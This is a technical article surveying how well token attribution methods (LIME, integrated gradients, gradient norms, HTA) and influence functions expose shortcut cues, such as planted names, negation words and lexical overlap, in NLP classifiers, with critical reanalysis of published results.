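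Eshuijs and colleagues compared HTA with LIME and integrated gradients on 1,000 positive reviews per test set, using one version of each review with the bad actor's name and one with a neutral name. They measured how well the size of the name's score distinguished the two versions. A method that gives every name a high score does badly on this test, which provides part of the control missing from the earlier planted-cue tests. But the test doesn't show whether the actor's name outranks the other words in the review, so the results aren't comparable with precision@k.

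HTA and LIME both separated the names better than integrated gradients. The two methods were about equal in AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen cue name gets a higher score than a randomly chosen neutral one. HTA did better in Cohen's d, the distance between the average scores in standard deviations, so its results depend less on the exact cut-off. It also needs much less computation than the other two.

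Across reviews without planted names, HTA and LIME each ranked 29 words from a list of strong sentiment words in a review's top five, compared with 16 for integrated gradients. In a review that ended with "Rating: 4/10", the highest-scoring word was "10" for HTA, "vampire" for LIME and "annoy" for integrated gradients. That is encouraging for HTA, but it is only one review. The paper also doesn't report which baseline it used for integrated gradients, a choice that made a large difference in BERT.

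HTA has an advantage in this comparison because the researchers designed it around the mechanism they had just found for actor names. They warn that it could mislead when a model combines words properly. The combined meaning may end up in the vector of a later token, such as the full stop, and HTA would then give that token a high score.

### Switching off the heads

If a few heads convert names into labels, disabling them should weaken the shortcut. In the model that Eshuijs and colleagues tested, disabling them reduced the average accuracy loss caused by a contradictory name from 30 points to 6, while accuracy with the original actors changed by less than a point. The bad actor's name now lowered accuracy on positive reviews by only 0.8 points, but the good actor's name still lowered accuracy on negative reviews by 11.3.

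Larger models may have similar attention heads. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) examines errors such as "An animal that cannot fly is a bird" in open-weight language models. Disabling some attention modules largely restored the models' preference for a correct answer. The paper traces the bias behind these errors to pretraining, so a developer could not have found it by searching a fine-tuning dataset for suspicious words.

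### Token scores in larger models

GPT-2 is tiny by current standards. In 2026, studies of larger decoder-only models mostly test token scores by replacing or removing words, without planting a cue first.

In *RIFT*, Jin, Dong and Li (2026) tested attribution scores on Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. In most of their prompts, the model must look up a letter in a list of records such as "river: M". They replaced each of 12 tokens per prompt with another of the same kind and measured how much the answer's logit changed relative to that of an irrelevant letter. They then compared how these effects and the attribution scores ranked the tokens. On the lookup prompts, gradient times input had a rank correlation of only 0.18 to 0.33 with these effects. Normalisation makes gradient times input less reliable in BERT and may contribute to the low correlation here too.

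Their own method scores a token by the strongest single route from that token to the answer through the attention layers. It reached 0.52 to 0.63 on the same prompts. Measurement noise limits how high any method can score, since two random replacements of the same token agreed at only 0.59 to 0.71. Attention rollout, an older method that adds up all the routes, mostly ranked tokens by how early they came in the prompt, so a developer using it to look for cues could easily mistake an early word for an important one.

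Jin and colleagues did not test LIME or integrated gradients. They computed the gradient norm, the method that found nearly every planted token in BERT, but they treated it as an alternative measure of influence and did not report how well it predicts the effect of a replacement.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, tested a wider range of methods on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They prompted the models to do five tasks, including sentiment classification on IMDB and SST-2. Then they deleted words at random, using the attribution scores to set each word's chance of being kept, and measured how much the output changed. If the scores are good, keeping high-scoring words should preserve the output, and removing them should change it.

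Huang and Chan first corrected a flaw in the existing version of this test. Methods that give high scores to many words keep more words, which makes it easier to preserve the output. On IMDB, random scores kept an average of 80 words, while one established method kept 8. Random scores beat every existing method in the comparison. They therefore raised the scores to a power chosen so that each method kept the same share of words.

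With this correction, every method beat random scores on average at preserving the output, though none was clearly best. The advantage appeared only when the methods kept more than half of the words. Removing high-scoring words was a harder test. On SST-2, random scores did better than all seven existing methods on both models. Only Huang and Chan's method beat random scores, narrowly and on one of the models.

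These results don't prove that the methods fail to find important words, partly because the tests replace removed words with zero vectors, which are unfamiliar to the models. Integrated gradients also had mixed results in a different test. It did slightly worse than random on both models when Huang and Chan deleted IMDB words in order of their scores, but clearly better than random when they restored words in that order. They also approximated the integral with only 16 steps, which is fewer than usual.

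More steps would take longer, but perhaps not too long. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey, calls integrated gradients unacceptably slow for large datasets and models. Huang and Chan needed 6.5 seconds per IMDB review with the 8-billion-parameter model. At that rate, 300 steps would take about two minutes per review, which is feasible for a few hundred reviews but not for a large training set.

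### Evidence that a person would choose

In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) reached a much more negative conclusion about integrated gradients. They joined a story passage to a science passage containing the answer to a question, then compared the total scores of the words that support the answer and of the story. Integrated gradients scored between −0.28 and −0.41 on this comparison in four decoder-only models, meaning that it gave the irrelevant story more weight than the evidence.

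A negative result is weaker evidence against a method than it looks, because the story usually has many more words than the evidence. Suppose a text of 80 tokens contains 40 tokens of story and 5 of evidence. A method that gave every token the same score would get (5 − 40) / 80, or about −0.44. The comparison has no random baseline to show how much of the effect comes from length. The scale is also unclear, because Pramanik and colleagues write that the scores for each text add up to one, which should limit their own method to 1, but they report values between 4.25 and 5.10 for it.

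A more basic problem is that GPT-4o and GPT-5 chose the evidence words, so a method that correctly exposed a shortcut would lose points on this test.

Agreement between attribution methods is also an unsafe substitute for measuring the effect of changing features. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) scored internal features of GPT-2 instead of words. Three methods agreed fairly well with one another (correlations of 0.42 to 0.80) but poorly with the effect of changing the features. The methods identified the affected features well above chance when a sentiment clause was added to a neutral sentence (AUROC 0.79), but performed close to chance when a sentiment word was deleted (0.52).

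*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects 926 real failures of small Qwen3 models on four benchmarks and uses token scores to ask which input tokens made a model prefer a wrong token to a right one. The scores come from a modified form of gradient times input that is better suited to these networks. The question had a clear answer only when replacing one token was enough to correct the model's course, which was the case for about 200 failures. The scores were informative for only some of these.

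### The missing test

Nobody appears to have repeated the planted-cue protocol on a large current model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of the field, still presents this protocol, by Bastings and colleagues, as the way to get controlled ground truth about what a model relies on. But recent methods papers tend to use tests like the one in *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), which blanks out the highest-scoring tokens in models of up to 32 billion parameters and measures how much the probability of the correct next token drops. This kind of test can show that the top-ranked tokens matter, but not whether the method missed a cue.

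Testing this on generative language models would not be especially difficult. A team could fine-tune an open-weight model on data with planted cues, or plant the cues in the labelled examples of a prompt. Until someone does, we won't know whether the settings that work best for BERT also work best for these models.

### When a low score is correct

A repeat with weaker cues would also need a different measure of success. Precision@k is suitable only if the planted cue should rank first in every text, which is reasonable to expect when the cue alone determines the label. But in the model trained with Tom Hanks in 0.1% of the reviews, his name lowered accuracy on negative reviews by only 0.1 points. A method that gave the name a low score there would probably be right, even though its precision@k would be low. Likewise, the scores of the planted terms in Yelp reviews fell with the strength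 of the cue, possibly because the model relied on them less.

Accuracy is a crude measure of how much a model relies on a cue. Suppose a name adds 2 to the logit for "positive". Adding it would change the prediction for a negative review with a logit of −1 but not for one with a logit of −3, even though its effect is the same in both. A better standard is the change in the logit when a neutral name replaces the cue, measured separately for each review. A good attribution method's scores should rise and fall with that change. Jin and colleagues use this kind of standard, but their results differ between replacements, which suggests averaging over several neutral names. Eshuijs and colleagues have the data to apply this standard, but they compare the scores of cue names and neutral names without checking whether a name's score matches its effect in the same review.

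The strength of a cue in the data can't replace this measurement, because models trained on the same data may differ. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) reports on very small transformers that could learn a shortcut, relying on the largest token in the input. In one setting, 28 of 30 training runs learned the shortcut and gave that token 93% of the attention on average. The other two, which differed only in their random seed, learned the real task and gave the largest token 31%.

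Larger classifiers also differ in which cues they rely on. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) used a language model to propose suspicious patterns in MultiNLI, kept those that correlated with a label, and edited them out of texts to see whether the predictions changed. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on only six. RoBERTa did not respond to patterns associated with contradiction that affected BERT, so a low attribution score for one of those patterns would be correct for RoBERTa but wrong for BERT. In sentiment classifiers, Ravuru and Srivastava found no reliance on any of the patterns that had passed their statistical tests.

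## Have token scores brought up negation words and other cues in real datasets?

The best-known case of token scores exposing an artifact that nobody had planted comes from Ribeiro and colleagues (2016). They trained a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, to tell posts in an atheism newsgroup from those in a Christianity newsgroup. It got 94% of held-out posts right. But when they explained one of its predictions with LIME, the important words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those came from the atheism group.

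Word counts would also have shown that skew, but LIME added evidence that the classifier was using it. Removing the headers didn't solve the problem, because the classifier then relied on the names of frequent posters.

To find out how much this mattered, Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages about atheism and 819 about Christianity. The classifier got only 57.3% of them right, when guessing would give 50%. A second version, trained after they removed many of the unhelpful words by hand, got 69.0%. The second version scored lower than the first on held-out newsgroup posts, at 88.6%, so anyone who chose by test accuracy would have picked the classifier that did worse on the web pages.

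They then asked crowd workers with no training in machine learning to choose the better of the two classifiers. Each worker saw explanations for six posts, with six words per explanation. The workers were good at this, and did best when LIME supplied the words and an algorithm chose posts that covered many important words. In another experiment, workers marked words that the weaker classifier should not use, and the researchers retrained it without them. After three rounds, and about 11 minutes of work per classifier, accuracy on the web pages improved considerably, although the workers never saw those pages.

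In a third experiment, this time with photos, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to recognise wolves by the snow behind them. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Twelve students mentioned snow as a possible feature before seeing any explanations, and 25 did so afterwards.

Snow and message headers are easy cues to recognize, since most people can tell that "Host" isn't a religious term. A follow-up, *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019), shows how easily a reader can miss a less obvious cue. It applied LIME to a classifier that separated posts about electronics from posts about cryptography. For one post, LIME consistently selected "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom". Netcom was an internet provider, and Sternlight was the surname of a frequent poster in the cryptography group, so LIME had brought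 up just the kind of cue that Ribeiro and colleagues warned about. The paper instead describes the words as relevant to the content and says they make the model seem very credible.

### Integrated gradients on MultiNLI

Negation words in NLI are harder to judge than names, because "not" often does determine the right label. Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, listed the words most closely tied to each label in MultiNLI. They then checked how often the words with the highest integrated gradients scores were on the list, which avoided judging words one by one.

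They ranked words by local mutual information:

LMI(word, label) = p(word, label) × log [ p(label | word) / p(label) ].

LMI is PMI multiplied by how often the word and the label occur together, so it favours common words. In the invented counts used earlier to compare PMI with z, the very common word with 40% of its occurrences under one label has 3.7 times the LMI of "nobody", and the rare word has an LMI near zero. The top 5% of words by LMI, which Du and colleagues call the head of the distribution, therefore include many stop words, punctuation marks and numbers, as well as "not", "no" and "never".

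They scored the words in a BERT model's training examples, and the top-scoring word came from the head in 25.3% of the examples. They conclude that such models rely too much on words from the head. But they give no figure for randomly chosen words, which would also often come from the head because common words make up much of any text. The last column shows what random choice would give if 30% of the words in each pair were in the head.

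| Words considered | Examples with a head word among them | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring word | 25.3% | 30% |
| Two highest | 51.3% | 51% |
| Three highest | 66.0% | 66% |

I chose 30% because it fits, and the real share could be lower or higher. Scores with no preference for the head could have produced nearly the same results, so these figures are not evidence that the model favours such words.

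They also found that the highest-scoring word was in the hypothesis for 75.8% of the entailment pairs, 94.6% of the contradictions and 96.3% of the neutral pairs. This result is harder to explain by chance, because premises are usually longer than hypotheses, so a randomly chosen word would be in the hypothesis less than half of the time.

But this does not show that the model ignored the premise. Du and colleagues placed an LSTM on top of BERT and computed integrated gradients only for that last part of the network. Its inputs are BERT's output vectors, one per token, and each already mixes information from both sentences. A high score at "not" could partly reflect what the premise contributed to that token's vector.

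In the same study, Du and colleagues planted a cue in NLI data by putting an unusual quotation mark at the start of the hypothesis in 10% of the entailment examples. They then trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on this data. When they added the mark to every hypothesis in a difficult test set, the three-label model labelled every example as entailment. The model clearly relied on the mark, but they don't report how often integrated gradients ranked it first.

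### Searching for words instead of scoring them

Gradients can also identify words that are not in the text. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) used them to search the vocabulary for single words that would push SNLI models towards a chosen label when placed in front of any hypothesis. For contradiction, the ten words found included "nobody", "nothing", "none" and "never", as well as "sleeping", "cats", "aliens" and "zombies". All ten were in the top 3% of SNLI words by PMI with contradiction, and "nobody" ranked first.

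The agreement was weaker for the other labels. Eight of the ten words for neutral were in the top 2%, but the list for entailment included "conspicuous" and "environments", which were in the bottom third. So the gradients of these models contain information about the best-known negation cues. But the search looks for words that would change many predictions if added, and doesn't measure how highly an attribution method would rank "nobody" in a hypothesis that already contains it.

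### When the lowest-ranked words matter

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, scored each word with gradient times input, deleted one of the lowest-scoring words, and rescored the rest, repeating this for as long as the prediction stayed the same. If the scores identify the words a model relies on, the remaining words should make sense as the basis for its prediction.

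Token scores usually didn't bring up negation words or other cues in real datasets. The SNLI hypotheses shrank to 1.5 words on average, with the premises left intact. In one example, the premise describes a well-dressed man and woman dancing in the street, and the hypothesis is "Two man is dancing on the street". The model predicted contradiction with 97.7% confidence. When only "dancing" was left in the hypothesis, the model still predicted contradiction, with 70.6% confidence, even though the premise plainly supports that word.

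People who saw the shortened hypotheses labelled only 28% of the entailment examples correctly, compared with 76% for the full versions. For contradictions, accuracy fell from 76% to 61%. People who saw a hypothesis shortened this way next to one with words deleted at random had no clear preference for the first.

The choice of attribution method is probably not to blame. This SNLI model was built on LSTMs, where gradient times input did well on planted cues, and Feng and colleagues report that measuring each word's effect by deleting it led to the same choices. They mainly blame overconfidence, because training doesn't teach a model to be unsure about fragments. I think artifacts may also contribute, since a different SNLI model gave the same label to 81.3% of a sample of the shortened examples, but the two models could also share a weakness in handling fragments.

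A ranking can also change abruptly. In a reading comprehension question about which company won a free advertisement, researchers removed one seemingly unimportant word, and "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important. A gradient ranking describes a model's response to one exact wording. The rank of "not" in one hypothesis, whether high or low, therefore doesn't establish whether the model would rely on "not" in a slightly different sentence.

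### From single texts to a list of suspects

Adding up scores over many texts makes such accidents less important. Ribeiro and colleagues did this in 2016 to choose which posts to show people. They defined each word's global importance as the square root of its summed absolute LIME scores, then repeatedly added the post whose explanation contributed the most importance not yet covered. This guarantees at least 63% of the best coverage possible for the same number of posts.

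The result is a small set of texts for a person to read. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, instead produced a list of suspicious words for a whole dataset, in three steps:

1. Average each word's importance over all the texts in which it occurs, with a penalty for rare words.
2. Calculate the same averages on a second dataset for the same task, and rank the words by how much more important they are in the first.
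3. Replace each remaining word with near-synonyms, and keep it only if the model's accuracy changes enough.

The second step is meant to remove words like "great", which matter in every kind of review, and leave words like "Spielberg", which matter only in film reviews. The third is meant to remove words like "delicious", which do express sentiment, but only in one domain, such as restaurant reviews.

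The first step subtracts a penalty of λ / log(1 + c) from the logarithm of a word's importance, where c is the number of times the word occurs. To rank equally with a word that occurs 1,000 times, a word that occurs 10 times needs about three times the average importance at λ = 4 and about 15 times at λ = 10. Wang and colleagues describe the method as not very sensitive to λ, but the top 50 words at these two settings overlap by only 56%.

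Later papers give different sources for the importance scores. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* describes the method as based on attention weights and warns that these can mislead in a search for shortcuts. Ravuru and Srivastava refer to model attributions and cite the paper that introduced integrated gradients. For its main results, the original paper used the attention weights in BERT's last layer from the start-of-text marker, whose vector goes to the classifier. It used integrated gradients only in one comparison.

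### How precise was the list?

To check the list, Wang and colleagues showed each word to three crowd workers, along with some of the sentences it came from, and asked whether the word determined the sentiment. They counted it as a true shortcut if it didn't. The table shows the share of true shortcuts among the top 50 words after each step.

| Dataset | Importance only | After comparing datasets | After replacing words |
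|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Yelp | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Amazon kitchen reviews | 78% | 100% | 100% |

The final shares among the top ten words were 40%, 60% and 100%. The kitchen list contains many product terms and brand names, such as "utensils", "Cuisinart" and "Pyrex". When integrated gradients replaced attention, the final share among the top 50 words was 34% on SST-2 and 60% on Yelp, so the choice between the two methods made little difference by this measure.

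The measure has a serious weakness, though. The workers judged whether a word expresses sentiment, and most words don't, so random words from the reviews would probably have scored well too. While the rising percentages show that the later steps removed sentiment words, they don't establish that the model relied on the words that remained.

Replacing a word gives some evidence of whether a model relies on it. In one negative review of a bread container, changing "bread" to "loaf" flipped the prediction to positive. But when Wang and colleagues masked the confirmed shortcuts and retrained the models, accuracy on other review datasets rose by at most 1.4 percentage points and sometimes fell. Either the models hadn't relied on these words much, or relying on them did little harm.

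A test with a known list of cues is more convincing. Wang and colleagues used a dataset of surgeons' and physicians' biographies from which other researchers had deliberately removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians. Twelve gendered words, such as "she" and "mr.", should therefore be shortcuts. The method ranked six of them in its top ten and nine in its top 50. The original model had evidently been using gender, since masking gendered words in training reduced the accuracy gap between men and women from 5.5 points to 0.9, mainly by lowering accuracy for women from 99.5% to 92.4%.

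These results are also a reason not to assume that high-scoring words are shortcuts, since only one of the 50 most important words in SST-2 passed as a shortcut before the later steps. Some recent methods make that assumption anyway. *DBR* (2025) computes integrated gradients and defines the top-scoring tokens of each text as its shortcut tokens. *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification* (2026) flags tokens above the 75th percentile in each text as potentially spurious, which would include "terrific" in many favourable reviews. It then replaces the flagged tokens and keeps the new text only if the predicted label stays the same. But if the label stays the same after all the flagged words are replaced, that is evidence that the model did not depend on them. Such methods may still make a classifier more robust, but developers can't use them to identify which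 words are artifacts.

### Why a second dataset may not help with negation

Comparing token scores across two datasets exposes a cue only if the second dataset lacks it. Ravuru and Srivastava argue that this is rarely the case when the biases come from a shared annotation protocol. For example, if a model gives "nobody" a high score on both SNLI and MultiNLI, subtracting one score from the other removes the word from the list of suspected cues. Replacing words with synonyms would not help much either, since "no one" predicts contradiction just as well. Wang and colleagues tested only sentiment and occupation, so they did not encounter this problem.

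Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* that a second dataset can also be expensive to collect. They instead compare which words a model treats as similar before and after fine-tuning. They selected Amazon reviews so that every review containing "movie" was negative. The closest words to "movie" included "film" and "music" before fine-tuning, and "disappointing" and "flawed" afterwards. But to turn this into a score, they used a reference model trained on data without the bias, which a developer looking for unknown artifacts wouldn't have.

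### What researchers have measured for negation words

No study appears to report how often a token attribution method ranks a negation word first when an NLI model relies on it, so there are no equivalent results to compare with the planted-cue results of Bastings and colleagues. Du and colleagues count "not", "no" and "never" together with thousands of other words, and Wallace and colleagues found their four negation words for contradiction by searching the vocabulary.

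Ravuru and Srivastava measured reliance on negation most directly, without using token scores. They edited negation words out of MultiNLI hypotheses while keeping the correct label the same, and the predicted probability of contradiction fell by about 8 points on average. This is an upper limit for the effect of negation alone, because the edits also removed any other suspicious patterns in the same pair.

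Researchers could use edits like these to measure the missing hit rate. They would take the original pairs in which removing the negation word clearly lowered the probability of contradiction, score their words with the gradient norm, integrated gradients and LIME, and count how often each method ranks the negation word first. They would also need pairs in which the edit made no difference as a control.

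## What does tracing a prediction to training examples add?

Token attribution can rank "not" as the most important word in a hypothesis, but it doesn't show how the model came to treat the word as a sign of contradiction. Instance attribution can help with this by ranking training examples by their importance to one prediction. If the top examples are all contradictions that contain "not" and otherwise have little in common with the text, a reader has good reason to suspect that the model is using the word as a shortcut. The reader may also notice cues that no single word carries, such as lexical overlap, if the hypotheses in the top examples all reuse words from their premises.

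### Influence functions step by step

The most direct way to measure a training example's importance to a prediction is to delete the example, retrain the model and compare the predictions. Doing this for each of 10,000 examples would take 10,000 training runs. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapts a technique from statistics to estimate the change in the prediction without retraining.

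Let L(z, θ) be the loss on example z, a number that grows as the model with parameters θ gives less probability to the right label. Training looks for the parameters that minimise the average loss over all n examples. The estimate then takes three steps:

1. Give example z a little extra weight ε, so that training would minimise the average loss plus ε × L(z, θ).
2. Estimate how the parameters would move in response: dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z). Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, and H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss.
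3. Multiply this by the gradient of the test input's loss to find out how that loss would change:

dL(test)/dε = −∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Deleting z amounts to setting ε to −1/n, so the expected change in the test loss is the last expression times −1/n.

Suppose a model's only parameter is θ, the number it predicts for every input, and its loss is (θ − y)²/2 when the true value is y. The best θ is the mean of the training values, and H is 1. If 100 training values have a mean of 5 and one of them is 9, the gradient for that value is 5 − 9 = −4, so deleting it should move θ by −0.04. For a test value of 6, the gradient is −1, so the loss should rise by 0.04. Recomputing the mean without the 9 gives an actual rise of 0.041.

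The Hessian accounts for how a change in the parameters would affect the loss on the other training examples. In a test with handwritten digits, Koh and Liang found that without the Hessian, every training image with the test image's label looked helpful, although many were harmful.

The formula assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it. Neither is true of BERT, so researchers add a small constant, called damping, to the diagonal of H to make the matrix invertible.

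### The cost

BERT's Hessian, H, would take up about 12 petabytes, according to *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP* (Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues, 2021). Programs approximate the product of H⁻¹ and the test gradient v without building H. They start with r = v and repeatedly replace r with v + r − Hr, using a few training examples at a time to compute Hr.

Han and colleagues used 2,500 such updates with eight examples each, and fine-tuned only the output layer and the last four of BERT's twelve layers. Even so, scoring 10,000 training examples for one test input took about ten minutes on one graphics processor. At that rate, 1,000 test inputs would take roughly a week.

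In *FastIF*, Guo, Rajani and colleagues (2020) needed more than two hours to find the influential training examples for a single test input on the full MultiNLI training set. They cut this to about a minute and a half on four processors, mainly by scoring only the 1,000 training examples whose final vectors were closest to the test input's. But this search misses most of the influential examples. Even the 5,000 closest examples included only about 20% of the most influential ones, and the 50,000 closest included about 60%. The search can find examples that share a cue, but it can't show that the most influential examples lack one.

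### Removing the influential examples

Han and colleagues first checked whether the estimates work for BERT. They trained one model on 10,000 SST-2 sentences and another on 10,000 MultiNLI pairs, with neutral and contradiction merged into a "non-entailment" label. They then ranked the training examples for 50 sentiment sentences and 30 HANS pairs. After removing a tenth of the training data, they retrained with five random seeds. The table gives the average change in the model's confidence in its original prediction, in percentage points.

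| Removed tenth | Sentiment | NLI |
|---|---|---|
| Most supportive | −6.00 (± 1.12) | −11.62 (± 2.09) |
| Most opposed | +0.17 (± 0.50) | +2.01 (± 1.44) |
| Least influential | −1.30 (± 0.54) | +1.01 (± 0.97) |
| Random | −1.67 (± 0.54) | +0.13 (± 1.07) |

The examples scored as most supportive clearly supported the predictions. The evidence for the opposing examples is weaker, especially in NLI, where their margin of error overlaps with that of a random tenth. The check also used groups of 1,000 examples, while a person looking for artifacts would read perhaps the top ten.

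A simpler ranking method also did well on a similar test. Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues ranked training examples by how close their final BERT vectors were to the test input's. On SST-2, removing the 500 closest examples lowered the predicted probability by up to 0.54. The drop was 0.53 when influence functions chose the examples and 0.02 when they were chosen at random. On MultiNLI, influence functions did better, with a drop of 0.41 compared with 0.27 to 0.31 for similarity. These influence functions covered only BERT's output layer, which cut the computing time per test input to less than a hundredth of a second.

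### Where token scores and influence disagree

Han and colleagues then compared influence functions with token scores. They removed the token with the highest, lowest or median score from each test text and ranked the training examples again. The table shows what percentage of the top 0.1% (ten examples) and the top 1% (a hundred examples) stayed in that group.

| Task | Removed token | Top 0.1% | Top 0.2% | Top 0.5% | Top 1% |
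|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Highest score | 65.2 | 68.8 | 71.4 | 72.0 |
| Sentiment | Median score | 84.2 | 86.7 | 88.9 | 89.1 |
| Sentiment | Lowest score | 75.6 | 77.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 |
| NLI | Highest score | 46.0 | 48.3 | 49.9 | 54.9 |
| NLI | Median score | 79.3 | 78.0 | 80.5 | 84.0 |
| NLI | Lowest score | 33.0 | 33.5 | 37.5 | 40.9 |

Han and colleagues expected that removing the highest-scoring token would change the ranking most, since that token contributes most to the prediction. It did in sentiment classification, but in NLI, removing the token that counted most against the prediction had the larger effect. In a related test, training examples that contained the highest-scoring token and had the predicted label were unusually influential in sentiment classification, but not in NLI. They conclude that the methods agree on sentiment and disagree on NLI, and suggest that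 highlighting single words doesn't suit a task that depends on relations between words.

That may be true, but the table supports a narrower conclusion. In both tasks, removing a token with an extreme score changed the influence ranking more than removing one with the median score. The token scores therefore identified words that affected the ranking, and the disagreement was mostly about the direction of their effect.

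The sign is also the least trustworthy part of these scores. They came from gradient times input on BERT, and Bastings and colleagues later found that this combination misses many planted cues, while the gradient's L2 norm finds nearly all of them. A weak method can't be the whole explanation, because Han and colleagues used the same one for sentiment. Another difference between the tasks is that the sentiment sentences came from the same source as the training data, while the HANS pairs came from templates that look little like MultiNLI.

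There is also a problem with the expectation itself. Both classifiers had two labels. If p is the probability of the predicted label and f its logit, the gradient of the test loss with respect to the parameters is

∇L(test) = −(1 − p) ∇f.

The factor 1 − p is the same for every training example, so a drop in confidence rescales all the influence scores without changing their order. The order changes only if ∇f changes direction, or if the prediction flips and the supporting and opposing examples swap places. Removing a word that counts against the prediction can change the direction of ∇f as much as removing one that supports it, so the NLI result doesn't necessarily contradict the token scores. Repeating the comparison with the gradient norm on ordinary MultiNLI pairs would help separate the effect of the method from that of the task.

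### Measuring a cue in the influential examples

Influence functions can provide evidence that an NLI model relies on word overlap, which highlighted words can't. In one HANS pair, the premise is "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" and the hypothesis is "The secretary encouraged the manager." BERT correctly predicted entailment. One of the most supportive training examples has "Because you're having fun" as both premise and hypothesis, and another pairs "Inverse price caps" with "Inward caps on price". Neither involves the passive voice, but in both the hypothesis repeats words from the premise, so BERT may have got the right answer from overlap alone.

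To turn this impression into a number, Han and colleagues fit a curve for each test input:

overlap = a × I² + b × I + c.

I is a training example's influence score in standard deviations, and overlap is the rate at which its hypothesis repeats words from its premise. If a is positive, overlap is higher at both ends of the ranking than in the middle. Both ends count because an example that has the cue but opposes the prediction also affects it. For example, an a of 0.0033 means that overlap is about 8 percentage points higher at five standard deviations from zero than at zero, averaged over the two ends. The same method works for negation or any other property a program can calculate. The table gives the average values of a, multiplied by 1,000.

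| Test pairs | Lexical overlap | Negation |
|---|---|---|
| HANS, predicted entailment | 3.28 | – |
| HANS, predicted non-entailment | 3.30 | – |
| Ordinary MultiNLI | 0.65 | – |
| HANS, true label entailment | 3.05 | −1.13 |
| The same pairs with a negated hypothesis | 0.53 | +0.27 |

Han and colleagues infer from the first two rows that the model detects overlap even when it predicts non-entailment. But the measure can't distinguish a model that followed the cue from one that overrode it. With two labels, explaining the opposite prediction reverses the sign of every influence score, and squaring the scores removes the sign.

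Han and colleagues also conclude that the model relies less on overlap in ordinary pairs than in HANS. This fits Joshi and colleagues' finding that BERT makes far fewer overlap errors on MultiNLI's own pairs. However, every HANS hypothesis consists entirely of words from its premise, while the 50 MultiNLI pairs were not selected for overlap. The coefficient may be lower for the MultiNLI pairs because the overlap cue was often weak or missing. Ordinary pairs with high overlap would have been a fairer comparison.

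The negated pairs give the most convincing result, because each pair serves as its own control. When "The lawyers saw the professor" became "The lawyers did not see the professor", training examples with negation went from unusually uninfluential to slightly influential, and the coefficient for overlap fell by more than four fifths. The model evidently responded to the new word. But adding "not" to these hypotheses also changes the correct label to non-entailment. A model that handled negation correctly should therefore draw on negated training examples too, so the measure can't distinguish a shortcut from correct use of the same word.

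It also requires someone to name the cue in advance. Han and colleagues say that finding a cue in the most influential examples is "necessary" but not "sufficient" for concluding that the model exploited it.

*Influence Tuning* (2021) used a different comparison for named cues. Han and Tsvetkov trained BERT to tell short texts from long ones, and started each text with a marker, A or B, that agreed with the length 90% of the time. For one long text that began with B, they compared the average influence scores of long training texts that began with B and those that began with A. The averages differed by 0.15 on a scale from −1 to 1.

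All of these texts had the same label, so the label can't explain the difference. But the scores may only reflect how similarly the model represents the texts. Han and Tsvetkov prove that if their score uses only the output weights for the shared label, it equals the cosine similarity of the two texts' final vectors. Those vectors could encode the marker even if the model doesn't use it to choose a label.

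### Why the top of the list can miss a shortcut

The factor 1 − p also appears in the gradient of each training example, where p is the probability the model gives to that example's label. The factor is 0.001 for an example whose label gets 99.9%, and 0.9, or 900 times as large, for a mislabelled example whose given label gets only 10%. Plain influence scores therefore tend to be larger for examples that the model has failed to learn. Han and Tsvetkov warn that the same few outliers can rank highest for many different test inputs, and they divide by the length of the gradients to prevent this.

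Outliers are a particular problem in a search for artifacts, because the examples that fit a shortcut are often the easiest for a model to learn. Outliers can also distort the quadratic measure. A training example ten standard deviations from zero has an I² of 100, so a few extreme examples can largely determine a.

Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues extended the overlap analysis to more ranking methods. They took HANS pairs that BERT had wrongly labelled as entailment, presumably because of overlap, and looked at the ten most influential MultiNLI examples for each. With plain influence functions, the average overlap in these examples was 0.44, barely above the 0.40 for randomly chosen examples. Dividing by gradient length raised it to 0.56, and ranking by similarity of the final vectors gave 0.56 or 0.57 with two of the three measures tested.

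If overlap did cause those errors, a model can rely on a cue that is hardly more common among its most influential training examples than among the rest. The condition that Han and colleagues call necessary would then not be necessary in practice, at least for plain influence functions. A developer who finds no common pattern in the top ten examples can't rule out a shortcut.

The reader also has to find the pattern, which may mean comparing several long texts. Pezeshkpour and colleagues later addressed this by highlighting the words that made each training example influential.

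### A dispute over reliability

Researchers have disputed since 2020 whether the scores measure influence at all. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) compared the estimates with the results of deleting examples and retraining. For one image of a handwritten digit, the rank correlation was 0.87 in a small network with 2,600 parameters but 0.22 in the much deeper ResNet-50. On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15.

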